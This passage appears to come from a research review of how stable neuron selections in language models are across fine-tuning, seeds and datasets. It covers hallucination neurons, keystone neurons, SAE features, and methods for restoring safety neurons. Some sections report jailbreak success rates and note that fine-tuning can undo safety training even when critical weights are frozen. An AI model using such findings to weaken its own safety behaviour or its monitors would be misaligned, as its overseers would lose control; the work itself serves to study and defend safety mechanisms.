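Herring and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning largely replaces the individual neurons but keeps their concentration in late layers.

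The overlap is low but higher than chance would produce. Even if all 200 neurons were in a single layer, two random sets would share only about five neurons in Llama and four in Qwen. Some of the same neurons therefore matter in both versions.

It is less clear whether fine-tuning replaced the other neurons, because there is no figure for how much the set overlaps when the method is repeated on the same model. The paper's default setup uses only eight prompts of each kind. If eight new prompts of each kind changed half of the neurons found in a single model, much of the turnover between the base and instruct versions could be due to the method. The scores also come from the last token of each prompt. Instruct models normally receive prompts in a chat format, and if only one of the two versions received them that way here, the paper would be comparing activations on different tokens.

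Training a model to follow instructions should hardly affect how it recalls capitals or matches verbs to subjects, yet at most 29% of the neurons for these tasks are found both before and after it. In Qwen, the overlap for refusal is even slightly higher than for verb agreement. Most of the turnover therefore seems to be a general effect of fine-tuning or of the method, so it isn't good evidence that fine-tuning built a new refusal mechanism.

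The stable layer pattern appears in all three tasks, so it isn't specific to refusal either. It may arise simply because the score favours neurons with large activations, which tend to be in late layers.

Cavus and colleagues found more continuity, though in very small sets. They compared the hallucination neurons of Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA with those of MedGemma 4B, a medical model built on Gemma 3 4B, on BioASQ. The sets contained nine and seven neurons and shared three, a Jaccard similarity of 0.23. Within Gemma, the similarity between the same two datasets was 0.29, so changing the model as well as the dataset lowered the overlap only slightly. This suggests that medical training left the selection largely intact, but the difference between 0.23 and 0.29 means little, since one more shared neuron would have raised 0.23 to 0.33.

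One of the three neurons, L26, N3593, is in MedGemma's set for BioASQ but not in Gemma's, a difference that medical training may have caused. The most direct test would be the overlap between these two sets, because they differ only in the model, but the paper doesn't report it. A natural reference for that overlap would be the average Jaccard similarity of 0.69 between Gemma's sets from different bootstrap samples of BioASQ.

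### How neurons' importance changes during training

In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed neurons through training without selecting a set first. In a mixture-of-experts model, each feed-forward layer consists of many small networks called experts, and a router sends every token to a few of them. To measure a neuron's importance, they multiplied its weight-times-activation score for each token by the weight that the router gives to the neuron's expert, then took the square root of the sum of the squares over all tokens.

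They ran successive checkpoints on the same 704 documents, 64 for each of eleven combinations of subject and format. For each combination and layer, they computed Spearman's correlation between the importance scores at neighbouring checkpoints. The table gives the medians for the models OLMoE and Instella. Supervised fine-tuning is the first stage of turning a base model into an instruct model, and preference training is the second.

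| Step | OLMoE | Instella |
|---|---|---|
| Base model to supervised fine-tuning | 0.972 | 0.853 |
| Supervised fine-tuning to preference training | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Preference training to final model | 0.999 | 0.998 |

Nearly all of the change happens during supervised fine-tuning. In Instella, this step altered the ranking more than either of the two preceding training stages. The changes after it were small and showed little consistency across documents. When Zhou and colleagues measured them on a second set of documents, the changes within experts correlated at only 0.15 to 0.18 with those on the first. A neuron set selected after supervised fine-tuning is therefore much more likely to remain valid in the final model than one selected in the base model.

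These correlations may be higher than in ordinary models with one network per layer. If the router uses one expert far more than another, all neurons in the more-used expert tend to outrank those in the other. Part of the stability thus comes from the router and the experts as a whole, whose importance rankings correlate at 0.99 in OLMoE and 0.91 in Instella between the base model and the supervised fine-tuned model. The documents were plain text without a chat format, so the test could miss changes that appear only in conversation, where models normally refuse requests.

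Pre-training changes the ranking far more than fine-tuning does. In OLMoE, the rankings at the first checkpoint (after 20 billion tokens) and the last (after 5 trillion) have an average correlation of only 0.34. In a third model, OpenMoE, the correlation between the rankings at 200 billion and 1.1 trillion tokens is 0.45.

Yet neurons were about as specialised by subject early in training as at the end. Zhou and colleagues selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for each subject, then repeated the selection with other documents on the same subject. After 20 billion tokens, the two sets shared 71% of their neurons, while sets for different subjects shared 21%. In the final instruct model, the figures were 74% and 24%. A method can therefore find a repeatable set of neurons at every checkpoint, but a different set at different checkpoints.

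Nandan and colleagues found more persistence during pre-training, though they studied "universal" neurons, which have a close counterpart in independently trained GPT-2 models. They compared checkpoints at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps. More than 80% of universal neurons remained universal from one checkpoint to the next, compared with about 6% if the status were reassigned at random each time. Persistence exceeded 90% in the last two of the twelve layers and was lowest around layers 3 to 5. It was slightly lower between the first and third checkpoints than between neighbouring ones.

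This is consistent with the large changes in OLMoE, whose checkpoints span a 250-fold increase in training, compared with a threefold increase for the GPT-2 checkpoints. Features that every model learns may also be unusually stable. Nandan and colleagues also searched for counterparts anew at each checkpoint, so a neuron could in principle come to respond to something else and still count as universal, as long as some neuron in the other models also responded to it.

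Gu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *NeuronMerge*, tested more directly whether neurons keep responding to the same kind of text. They collected 1,200 texts, 300 each of general web text, mathematics, Python code and English–Chinese translations, and assigned each neuron to the most common category among the ten texts on which it was most active. They compared Qwen2.5 7B with three fine-tuned versions, one each for mathematics, code and translation, and most neurons kept their category in all three. They draw this conclusion for both the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 series, but the comparison they describe uses Qwen2.5 7B and its variants.

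Using only four categories makes the test lenient, because a "code" neuron that switches from responding to brackets to responding to variable names would stay in its category. The fine-tuning was also light, with two passes through the data at a low learning rate. Heavier training, such as turning a base model into an instruct model, could change neurons more. Gu and colleagues report that the cosine similarity between a neuron's weights before and after fine-tuning reached 0.999, where 1 means the weights point in exactly the same direction. That figure is a maximum, so it doesn't describe the typical neuron.

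### How a high correlation can coexist with low overlap

These results are compatible for the same reason that two analyses can correlate at 0.8 and still share only 38% of their top 1%. The table repeats that calculation for scores before and after fine-tuning, again assuming a joint normal distribution, and gives the percentage of top-scoring neurons that remain in the top set after fine-tuning.

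| Correlation | Top 6.25% | Top 0.1% | Jaccard for the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 95% | 92% | 0.84 |
| 0.99 | 89% | 81% | 0.68 |
| 0.97 | 81% | 68% | 0.51 |
| 0.85 | 58% | 34% | 0.20 |

Even at a correlation of 0.99, nearly one in five neurons in the top 0.1% drops out. At 0.85, roughly Instella's figure for supervised fine-tuning, only about a third remain. Most neurons in the top 0.1% are just above the cut-off, so a small change can move them out.

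The table is an illustration, not an estimate for any particular model. Real importance scores aren't normally distributed, and the correlations from Zhou and colleagues are rank correlations, although for normal data these differ from Pearson correlations by only about 0.01 here. The real overlap will be higher than in the table if a few neurons score far above all others, and lower if fine-tuning mainly affects the neurons involved in the behaviour under study.

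The column for the top 6.25% can be roughly compared with the repeat overlaps that Zhou and colleagues measured. At OLMoE's correlation of 0.97, supervised fine-tuning would preserve about 81% of the set if the text stayed the same. Switching to other documents on the same subject preserved 74% in the final model, so fine-tuning would change OLMoE's sets slightly less than new documents do. In Instella, fine-tuning would preserve about 58%, compared with 64% to 68% for new documents, so it would change the sets slightly more.

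The overlaps of 8.5% to 29% that Herring and colleagues found are also less surprising, because under the same assumption they correspond to correlations of roughly 0.6 to 0.85 between the base and instruct models' scores. The top of that range matches Instella's correlation.

Neurons selected by contrast are scored by the difference between their average activations on two kinds of prompt, and this score can be less stable than the activations themselves. Subtracting the averages removes anything a neuron does equally on both kinds of prompt, which may be the most stable part of its behaviour. Suppose that neurons' averages on harmful and harmless prompts correlate at 0.9 in the base model, and that fine-tuning adds independent noise to each average, so that both still correlate at 0.97 with their old values. The differences between the averages would then correlate at only 0.78 with their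 old values, and only about a quarter of the top 0.1% of neurons would stay the same. A model could therefore show both a correlation of 0.97 for importance and a low overlap for neurons selected by contrast.

Studies of fine-tuning could avoid this extra step by reporting both the correlation and the overlap between checkpoints at several set sizes. Researchers can calculate both from scores they already have.

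### Applying an old probe to a base model

Gao and colleagues tested whether H-Neurons exist before instruction training. They applied probes trained on six instruct models to the corresponding base models, without retraining the probes. Base models are trained to continue text and often don't give a short answer to a question, so they added "Answer:" after each question and stopped generation at the end of the line. Because activations often become larger or smaller during fine-tuning, they measured AUROC, which doesn't depend on the probe's threshold.

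The probes did better than chance in all six base models and on all three question sets. In the two Mistral models, AUROC on TriviaQA was above 0.86. Gao and colleagues conclude that H-Neurons originate in pre-training.

The result is good evidence that, in the base model, these neurons already carry information about errors. It is weaker evidence that they carry more of it than other neurons do, because the probes were compared with guessing. In the instruct models, probes that used random neurons also beat guessing on TriviaQA. A better baseline would be a probe trained on random neurons in the instruct model and applied to the base model in the same way. Gao and colleagues also didn't repeat the selection in the base models, so it is unknown whether it would find the same neurons there.

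They also measured how much instruction training changed each H-Neuron's weights. They compared the direction of the neuron's row in U and column in D before and after training, standardised the two changes, and averaged them. They then ranked all neurons in the model from 0 (changed most) to 1 (changed least), so random neurons would have an average rank of 0.5. The H-Neurons in Mistral Small averaged about 0.97, which puts them among the least changed in the model. The averages in the Gemma and Llama models were above 0.58. The differences from the random average were statistically significant, but may be as small as 0.08.

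The measure leaves out the gate matrix G, which largely determines when a neuron is active. It also can't detect changes in a neuron's inputs. Small weight changes are therefore consistent with H-Neurons keeping their function, but they don't establish it. The successful probe transfer is more direct evidence because it uses the activations.

### Repairing safety with old neurons

Fine-tuning on a new task often makes a model less safe, even if the developer didn't intend it. Two studies use neurons located before fine-tuning to restore safety afterwards.

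*NLSR*, by Yi, Zheng and colleagues, introduced one of the methods that Li and colleagues tested on ten datasets. Its "neurons" are positions in the two matrices of a LoRA adapter. Yi and colleagues first trained adapters to make Llama 3 8B safer. They then extrapolated to an even safer reference model by moving the adapter weights further in the direction they had moved during preference training. In this reference model, they selected the positions most important for safety.

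Yi and colleagues next fine-tuned the original safety-trained model on 1,000 examples of a new task, such as classifying film reviews, with 5% harmful examples mixed in. They compared the weights at the selected positions with those in the reference model, layer by layer. The fewer positions they selected, the less similar the weights were. They read this as a sign that fine-tuning substantially damages safety-critical neurons.

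But the fine-tuning started from the safety-trained model, not the reference model. The two models already differed, and the extrapolation may have changed the most safety-relevant weights the most. Some of the low similarity could therefore predate the fine-tuning. Comparing the reference model with the safety-trained model before fine-tuning would show how much.

The repair itself has a better control. Yi and colleagues copied the reference weights into the selected positions, in the layers that had deviated most, and measured how often the model gave harmful responses to harmful requests:

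| Positions repaired | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| None | 56.6% |
| Random | 46.1% |
| Selected with Wanda | 31.4% |
| Selected with SNIP | 30.1% |
| Selected with NLSR | 20.4% |

Repairing random positions accounts for about 10 of the 36 percentage points gained with NLSR. Yi and colleagues attribute this to safety-critical positions that the random sets included by accident. Another possible reason is that all the copied weights come from a safer model, so copying any of them could make the fine-tuned model safer. The positions chosen in the reference model are still better targets than random ones. This could be true even if fine-tuning changed their role, because the repair overwrites whatever the fine-tuned model learned there.

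*NeST* relies more heavily on safety neurons staying at the same indices after fine-tuning. Its probes select these neurons in ten parent models, which are already instruct models, and it reuses the indices in one fine-tuned variant of each. The variants include a version of Qwen2.5 7B for financial reasoning, a medical version of Llama 3.2 3B and a Korean version of Gemma 7B. *NeST* then trains only those neurons, using harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers. Neurons that had similar activations in the parent model form a group and receive the same weight change.

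Attacks designed to bypass safety training succeeded 44.5% of the time on average in the parent models and 53.8% in the variants. The increase was largest for Phi-4-mini, from 25.7% to 58.0% after training on reasoning in Chinese. After *NeST* retrained the safety neurons, the average fell to 0.8%, and no variant exceeded 1.6%. Developers therefore do not need to search for safety neurons again in every variant.

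The neurons may not have kept their role in the variants, because retraining can give neurons a new one. Retraining adjusts whichever weights are left trainable until the model refuses harmful requests, and it might succeed with many different sets of neurons. The results for the ten variants don't include the obvious control, which is to train the same number of random neurons from the same layers, in groups of the same sizes.

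In the parent models, training a small LoRA adapter on the same data, without selecting any neurons, lowered the success rate of attacks from 44.5% to 7.6%, so most of the improvement can come from the training data alone. The choice of neurons can still matter for training. Leng and Xiong found that training selected neurons helped a model a lot on classification tasks, while training random ones hardly helped.

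Two further checks, neither requiring retraining, would test whether the neurons kept their role. The first would rerun the probes in each variant and compare the selected neurons with the parent's. If the Jaccard similarity were close to 0.77, the average between probe seeds within one model, fine-tuning would have changed the selection little. The second would switch off the parent's safety neurons in the variant before repairing it. If this reduced refusals more than switching off random neurons from the same layers, the parent's neurons would still be contributing to safety in the variant.

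## What overlap does and does not show about a neuron's role

Overlap measures how consistently a method picks the same neurons. High overlap across datasets does not prove that those neurons are responsible for the behaviour, because a method can keep finding a neuron for unrelated reasons. A behaviour can also have a real mechanism even if its neurons change with the dataset, since the mechanism may involve far more neurons than any method selects.

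### High overlap without a specific role

Some neurons are very active on almost any text, so searches find them no matter what the researcher is looking for. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) deliberately searched for these neurons, counting any row or column of an attention or feed-forward weight matrix as a neuron. They gave each model four prompts: a general-knowledge question, a mathematics problem, a programming task and a word problem in Chinese. For each prompt, they averaged the size of every neuron's activation over the response and kept the most active neurons in each matrix. They then took the neurons that were kept for all four prompts and looked for a very small top-ranked group whose removal made the model fail.

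Ji and colleagues found 90 "keystone neurons" among the 1.2 million neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When they repeated the search with five separate groups of prompts, the average pairwise overlap (IoU) between the resulting sets was between 74% and 97%, depending on the model. Switching off the keystone neurons lowered the scores on all four benchmarks to zero in every model, while switching off the same number of random neurons usually did little damage.

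These neurons are stable and have a large causal effect, but they aren't specific to any task. Part of their stability comes from the search itself, because a neuron that is highly active on four very different prompts will probably be highly active on four more. The prompt groups also repeat the same instructions for the multiple-choice and mathematics questions.

Ji and colleagues describe the effect as a loss of all capabilities, which overstates the damage for some models. Guessing on four-option questions would score about 25%, so a model that scores zero is no longer giving usable answers. But the perplexity of Qwen3 8B on web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5, so that model could still predict text fairly well.

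Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, found even smaller sets. They added random noise to a model's input 100 times and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed. They then switched neurons off in that order until perplexity rose at least tenfold. This took between 3 and 45 neurons in each of 21 models. Most of these neurons are in the component that applies the matrix D, and appear to be coordinates of the layer's output h, not of z.

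Qin and colleagues found the same three neurons in a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek with each of 16 inputs, which covered several languages and types of text. Neurons they found in one model were also critical in related models. Switching off the three found in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct raised the base model's perplexity from 5.5 to 51,351. Switching off seven neurons found in Llama 3.3 70B had a similar effect in Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B.

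Neurons like these could pass every stability test in a study of refusal or hallucination if higher activation raises a neuron's score. Researchers can rule them out by repeating the selection on unrelated text and checking whether switching the neurons off also harms performance on unrelated tasks.

A method can also select the same neurons on two datasets because the datasets share a confound. Suppose a model often gets questions about obscure people wrong. Neurons that respond to rare names will then predict errors in any trivia dataset that includes such questions, and a hallucination probe may select them on each one. But these neurons would be just as active when the model answers such a question correctly. Comparing right and wrong answers about equally obscure people would expose the problem.

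A third cause of misleading agreement is an arbitrary choice that both runs share. For example, earlier work matched features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 using sparse autoencoders (SAEs), auxiliary networks trained to find features in a model's activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that every SAE in the collection used had started from the same random seed, and Paulo and Belrose think the good matches probably depended on this. *Aligned Training* (2026) likewise attributes the apparent stability of one SAE design to shared starting values. A shared seed may also explain part of the 0.90 overlap between the safety neurons in *NeST*.

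### Low overlap with a real mechanism

Correlated neurons can substitute for one another, which is probably why Cavus and colleagues' hallucination probes worked across datasets even when the probes had no neurons in common.

The mechanism can also be a direction, meaning a weighted sum over many neurons. Suppose a model represents "this request is harmful" with weights of equal size, some positive and some negative, on all 10,240 neurons of a layer. Two researchers estimate the weights from separate datasets, and each estimate has a random error about a tenth the size of the weight. The cosine similarity between the two estimated directions is about 0.99. But if each researcher reports the 100 neurons with the largest weights in absolute value, the errors alone determine the lists, which will share about one neuron, as random lists would.

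In this case, researchers should compare the full directions. For real probes, comparing outputs on the same new examples may be better. When there are more neurons than training examples, many different sets of weights fit the data equally well, so two probes can have different weights but make nearly the same predictions.

Sets with little overlap aren't always interchangeable, though. In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) selected language neurons with LAPE and with their own method, which counts how often a neuron's activation exceeds a high percentile. The two methods found largely different neurons. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions in English and tested it in Chinese, while fixing one method's "Chinese neurons" at their average activation for Chinese text. The share of exactly correct answers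 fell from 56% to 10% with the LAPE neurons but rose to 61% with the others.

The two sets of neurons have different effects in the model, so redundancy can't fully explain the low overlap. Intervening on both sets in the same way is a good general test. If the effects match on several tasks, the sets may be interchangeable.

### Three attempts to change behaviour through H-Neurons

Three groups have changed the activations of H-Neurons to see whether these neurons cause hallucinations, and they reached different conclusions.

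| | Gao and colleagues | Cavus and colleagues | Vaddi and Vaddi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Six instruct models | Gemma 3 4B, MedGemma 4B | Qwen2.5 3B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B |
| Activations multiplied by | 0 to 3 | 0 and 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Outcome | Compliance with misleading or harmful prompts | Share of correct answers | Hallucination rate in six subjects |
| Control neurons | None described | Random, from the same layers | Random |
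| Result | Compliance generally rises with the factor | Switching off lowers accuracy by 2.4 and 0.9 points | No significant change |

Gao and colleagues think that H-Neurons make a model comply too readily, and that hallucination is one result. They measured how often models accepted a false premise, followed false information in the prompt, gave up a correct answer when challenged, and answered harmful requests. Compliance rose by an average of about 3.0 percentage points per unit of scaling in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. The rise wasn't always steady. Gemma 3 4B, for instance, gave up correct answers more often at first and then less often.

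The main weakness of this experiment is the lack of control neurons. Tripling activations can impair a model in general, and an impaired model may miss a false premise or abandon a correct answer. General damage is a less natural explanation for the drop in compliance when the neurons were suppressed. A good control would scale random neurons that are in the same layers and contribute about as much to the output. Most neurons contribute little to any one token, so scaling neurons chosen purely at random may have almost no effect.

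Cavus and colleagues measured accuracy instead. If H-Neurons cause wrong answers, switching them off should raise accuracy, but accuracy fell from 49.6% to 47.2% on TriviaQA and from 48.6% to 47.7% on BioASQ. Doubling their activations also lowered accuracy, to 49.0% on TriviaQA and 46.7% on BioASQ.

The control results make the effect harder to interpret. Switching off random neurons lowered accuracy on TriviaQA to 48.2%, so only 1.0 point of the 2.4-point drop is specific to the H-Neurons. On BioASQ, switching off random neurons gave an accuracy of 50.4%, higher than the unmodified model's. Cavus and colleagues report that the drops from switching off H-Neurons are statistically significant on both datasets, but they tested them against the unmodified model, not against the random-neuron control. They also didn't check whether the intervention harmed other abilities.

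Vaddi and Vaddi used 200 questions per subject. Switching off the H-Neurons for a subject changed its hallucination rate by an average of 0.19 percentage points (p = 0.32), or about seven answers out of 3,600. Tripling their activations changed it by even less. They conclude that H-Neurons are reliable markers of hallucination, but that so few neurons have too little influence to control it.

Their test may have missed small effects. Five of the six subjects used questions with fixed options, and the model always gave its most likely answer, so an intervention showed up in the results only if it changed which answer was most likely. The probes select both neurons that predict correct answers and neurons that predict errors. If the intervention included both kinds, their effects could have cancelled out.

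The three results are compatible, because a neuron could make a model more willing to go along with a prompt without changing which facts it can recall. This could also explain why accuracy fell in the study by Cavus and colleagues, who counted refusals as wrong answers. A less compliant model may decline more questions, including some it would have answered correctly. Reporting correct, wrong and declined answers separately would test this explanation.

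Some evidence, from experiments without a control, suggests that H-Neurons affect compliance, but there is little evidence that they control factual errors. However, Gao and colleagues chose the probe's penalty partly to protect TriviaQA performance, so their sets are less likely to include neurons that the model needs for correct answers. An experiment that measured both compliance and accuracy, using the same neurons and matched controls, would resolve much of the disagreement.

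### Why switching neurons off may have little effect

Ablating neurons can leave a model's behaviour unchanged even if they normally contribute to it, because other parts of the model may compensate. Qin and colleagues found an example of this when they switched off every combination of the four critical neurons in two Llama models. The table shows the resulting perplexity.

| Critical neurons switched off | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
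|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| One | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

In the smaller model, switching off all four neurons together raises perplexity by more than a million, while the increases from switching off each one alone add up to only 1.6. A researcher who tested the neurons one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered much. Qin and colleagues suggest that the remaining neurons partly compensate for one that is switched off.

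This can happen through redundancy, when other neurons already carry the same signal and later layers can use it without any adjustment. Compensation can also be a side effect of normalisation. Most current models rescale the token's vector to a standard length before each attention or feed-forward part. Suppose two contributions at right angles have lengths 3 and 4, so the whole vector has length 5. After rescaling to length 1, the contributions are 0.6 and 0.8. If an ablation removes the first, rescaling gives the second a length of 1.0 instead of 0.8, although the neurons that produced it haven't changed. Later neurons may also become more active because the ablation changed their inputs.

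Researchers could reduce the problem of redundancy by switching off the selected neurons together with those that correlate strongly with them, then comparing the effect with that of switching off a random group of the same size. None of the three H-Neuron studies did this, so redundancy could still explain the small effects on accuracy.

Setting an activation to zero may also be a poor way to switch a neuron off, because zero can be close to its normal value. When Mondal and colleagues zeroed the Vietnamese neurons that their own method found in Mistral Nemo, the share of exactly correct answers to Vietnamese questions stayed at 39%. When they instead set each neuron to the 10th percentile of its activation values, the share fell to 0%. A lack of change after zeroing therefore doesn't show that neurons are irrelevant. The drop to 0% doesn't prove that these neurons are essential for Vietnamese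 either, because holding many neurons at unusually low values can disrupt a model whatever their role.

### Locating knowledge and editing it

Several years ago, research on factual knowledge encountered the problem that finding neurons does not by itself explain a behaviour. In 2021, Geva and colleagues proposed that feed-forward layers work like a memory, in which some weights detect a pattern in the text and others supply matching information. Dai and colleagues went further and identified "knowledge neurons", which they took to store individual facts. As evidence, they showed that amplifying or suppressing these neurons changed how strongly the model expressed a fact.

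In many papers, researchers changed the components they had located and treated a change in behaviour as confirmation. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that this test alone doesn't show that edits work better where the localisation is stronger, that editing those components is necessary, or that they are the best place to edit.

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) note that Geva and colleagues had found neurons that respond to shallow patterns, such as periods of time ending in the letter "a", and they call the step from such patterns to stored knowledge ambitious. Cavus and colleagues cite this paper as a reason to doubt that knowledge-neuron interventions locate knowledge, since the effects could come from more diffuse mechanisms.

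Mondal and colleagues later trained models on English data to see whether performance improved in other languages. Of the neurons in the feed-forward layers, they updated only the language neurons. On a test of logical inference in Vietnamese, Llama 3.1 8B reached 80.1% to 80.2% accuracy with this method, compared with 80.5% for the standard approach, and training random neurons worked about as well. However, they also trained the attention layers and the output classifier, which may have left the selected neurons little to contribute.

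In other recent work, Ji and colleagues trained only the keystone neurons of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 10,000 mathematics problems. The model's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 29% to 50%, compared with 45% when they trained all the weights. This shows that training very few neurons can be enough to improve accuracy. But they didn't train an equal number of random neurons for comparison, so the result doesn't show that keystone neurons are the right ones to train.

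### Are other units more stable?

Since individual neurons are often unstable, researchers may prefer to study larger units or units extracted from the activations. The studies of safety datasets and protein models found that whole layers and attention heads tend to recur more reliably. But chance overlap is also higher when there are fewer units to choose from. Two random choices of 10 out of 32 layers share about three on average, which gives a Jaccard similarity of roughly 0.19. Finding the same layer again also gives little information about which of its thousands of neurons matter.

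Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features were a promising alternative, because researchers designed SAEs to separate the meanings that can be mixed in a single neuron. An SAE turns a model's activations into a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once, and then reconstructs the activations from them. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the reconstruction.

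Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed for the starting weights. Features have no fixed numbering, so the researchers matched each feature in one SAE to a counterpart in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times. Only 42% of features were shared in Pythia 160M and 30% in Llama 3 8B. For neuron sets of equal size, the same overlaps would give Jaccard similarities of 0.27 and 0.18.

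These figures aren't directly comparable with the overlap between H-Neuron sets from different seeds, because SAE features count as shared if they are similar, whereas neurons must have the same index. But they do show that SAE features, like H-Neurons, depend on the seed. Unlike L1 probe training, SAE training can settle into many different solutions, and the starting weights affect which one it reaches.

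The overlap also depends on the SAE's settings. It was higher for smaller SAEs, after longer training, and when training used an L1 penalty instead of a rule that keeps a fixed number of features active. Some features that appeared in only one SAE were still easy to interpret, so an interpretable feature won't necessarily appear in another training run.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the features that fail to reappear. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature had a close match in the other SAEs. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of runs. That is much higher than the 42% in Pythia, but the GPT-2 study compared only decoder vectors, let several features share a match, and used smaller SAEs.

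Most features reappeared in almost every run or in almost none. Removing stable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The comparison used more unstable features because they are active less often. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial properties of the text, such as word fragments and punctuation.

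Together, the unstable features from one seed spanned a subspace, or lower-dimensional region, of the activation space that closely matched the subspace from other seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that SAEs often find the same subspace but divide it into features differently, much as the same map can be described with axes that point north and east or north-east and south-east.

The agreement between these subspaces is less impressive than it sounds because the subspaces are large. Their effective dimension is about 59% to 65% of the whole space, and a random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would capture about 60% of the variance of vectors pointing in random directions. Researchers should therefore report agreement between subspaces next to the value for random subspaces of the same dimension, as they should for neuron sets.

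A stable subspace is useful for detecting or changing a signal, but it doesn't identify individual parts of the mechanism. If H-Neurons vary while the subspace they represent stays the same, a researcher could reasonably claim to have located a hallucination signal, but not a small set of neurons responsible for it.

### Using a fixed list of neurons after an update

Suppose a developer has a list of neurons for some behaviour and then fine-tunes the model. Whether the list is still useful depends on whether the developer wants to monitor, patch or freeze the neurons.

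*Monitoring* means reading the neurons' activations to detect the behaviour. It can work even if the neurons don't cause the behaviour or a new search finds different ones, as long as their activations still indicate it. The most likely problem is that the alarm threshold no longer fits the new activations, so a developer should set it again using labelled responses from the updated model. For a target false-alarm rate of 5%, 500 correct answers are enough to get the actual rate within about two percentage points of the target. If AUROC has fallen too, a new threshold won't help, and the probe needs retraining.

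*Patching* means overwriting or rescaling the neurons' activations while the model runs. Using it on an updated model requires evidence that the neurons still affect the behaviour there, and the right values may have changed. Even typical values can be harmful. When Ji and colleagues fixed each keystone neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at its average activation, all four benchmark scores fell to zero. Patching also erases whatever else a neuron contributes, and Mondal and colleagues use this to explain why patching language neurons did not consistently improve results.

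A patch's effect also depends on its strength. In Llama 3.3 70B, halving the activations of the seven critical neurons raised perplexity only from 5.5 to 6.1, but reducing them to 30% of their original values raised it to about 2,200. Testing a mild patch therefore can't show that a stronger one is safe. Developers should test the exact patch they plan to use, including its effect on unrelated tasks.

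*Freezing* means keeping the neurons' weights fixed during fine-tuning in the hope of preserving a behaviour such as refusal. The behaviour can still change, because changes in other layers can alter the frozen neurons' inputs or how their output is used, and training can strengthen other neurons that counteract them. Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning could still undo a model's safety training when they froze the weights they had identified as critical for safety. A developer who freezes safety neurons still needs to measure how often the updated model refuses harmful requests, and compare that rate with the rate for a model fine-tuned in the same way without freezing.
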